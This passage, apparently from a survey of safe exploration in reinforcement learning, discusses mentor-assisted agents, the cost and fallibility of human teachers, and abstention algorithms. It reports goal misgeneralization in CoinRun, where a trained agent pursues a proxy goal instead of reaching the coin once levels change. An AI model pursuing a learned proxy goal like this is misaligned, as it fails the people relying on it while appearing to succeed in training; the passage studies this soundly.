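Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, show how this can fail. They tested students in CoinRun, a video game about reaching a coin. A student can score well in training by learning a simpler goal that happens to lead to the coin, and then pursue the wrong goal when the levels change. Students consistently performed better when they could ask for help. But when the decision to ask depended on the state of the student's own network, the student asked only after it had made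 a mistake. The network didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so it could not detect that the coin had moved. A student like this would measure two levels as close together even though they required different actions.

Real teachers fall short of the assumptions too. If a person took ten seconds to answer each query, a student with one feature would take up 88 hours of their time over a million steps, and a student with 10 features nearly 1,500 hours. People also make mistakes, as the experienced operators in *Q-OIL* did in many of their corrections. Those mistakes weren't necessarily dangerous, so they don't show how often people walk into traps. But Kosoy's theorem requires a teacher who never walks into one, and no one has shown that a human teacher meets that requirement.

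These are good reasons not to rely on the guarantees in a real system. They don't make a fixed budget and random exploration any safer, because the student in the example dies from its own random actions, however large its network is. A large learner could follow Plaut, Zhu and Russell's rule and ask before any action that its teacher hasn't taken in a similar state. Without a perfect measure of similarity, it would sometimes fail to ask. To find out how often, experimenters would have to count the fatal actions that the student took without asking, because average reward and learning speed wouldn't show this.

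Capable teachers may be too expensive or impractical to provide at scale, so Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a student that has no teacher to ask and chooses on each step whether to act or abstain, which means doing nothing. A bad action can do unlimited harm, so a student that acts on its first step whatever the situation can have infinite expected regret. If every situation the student meets is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

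Plaut's algorithm explores only where it can guarantee that an error wouldn't be catastrophic, which in practice means close to familiar situations. If situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, its average regret falls to zero, though the limit on regret again grows exponentially with the number of features. Abstaining must also be safe, as it is when a program that reads X-rays leaves a difficult one to a doctor. It isn't safe for a program flying a helicopter, which will crash if the program does nothing in mid-air.
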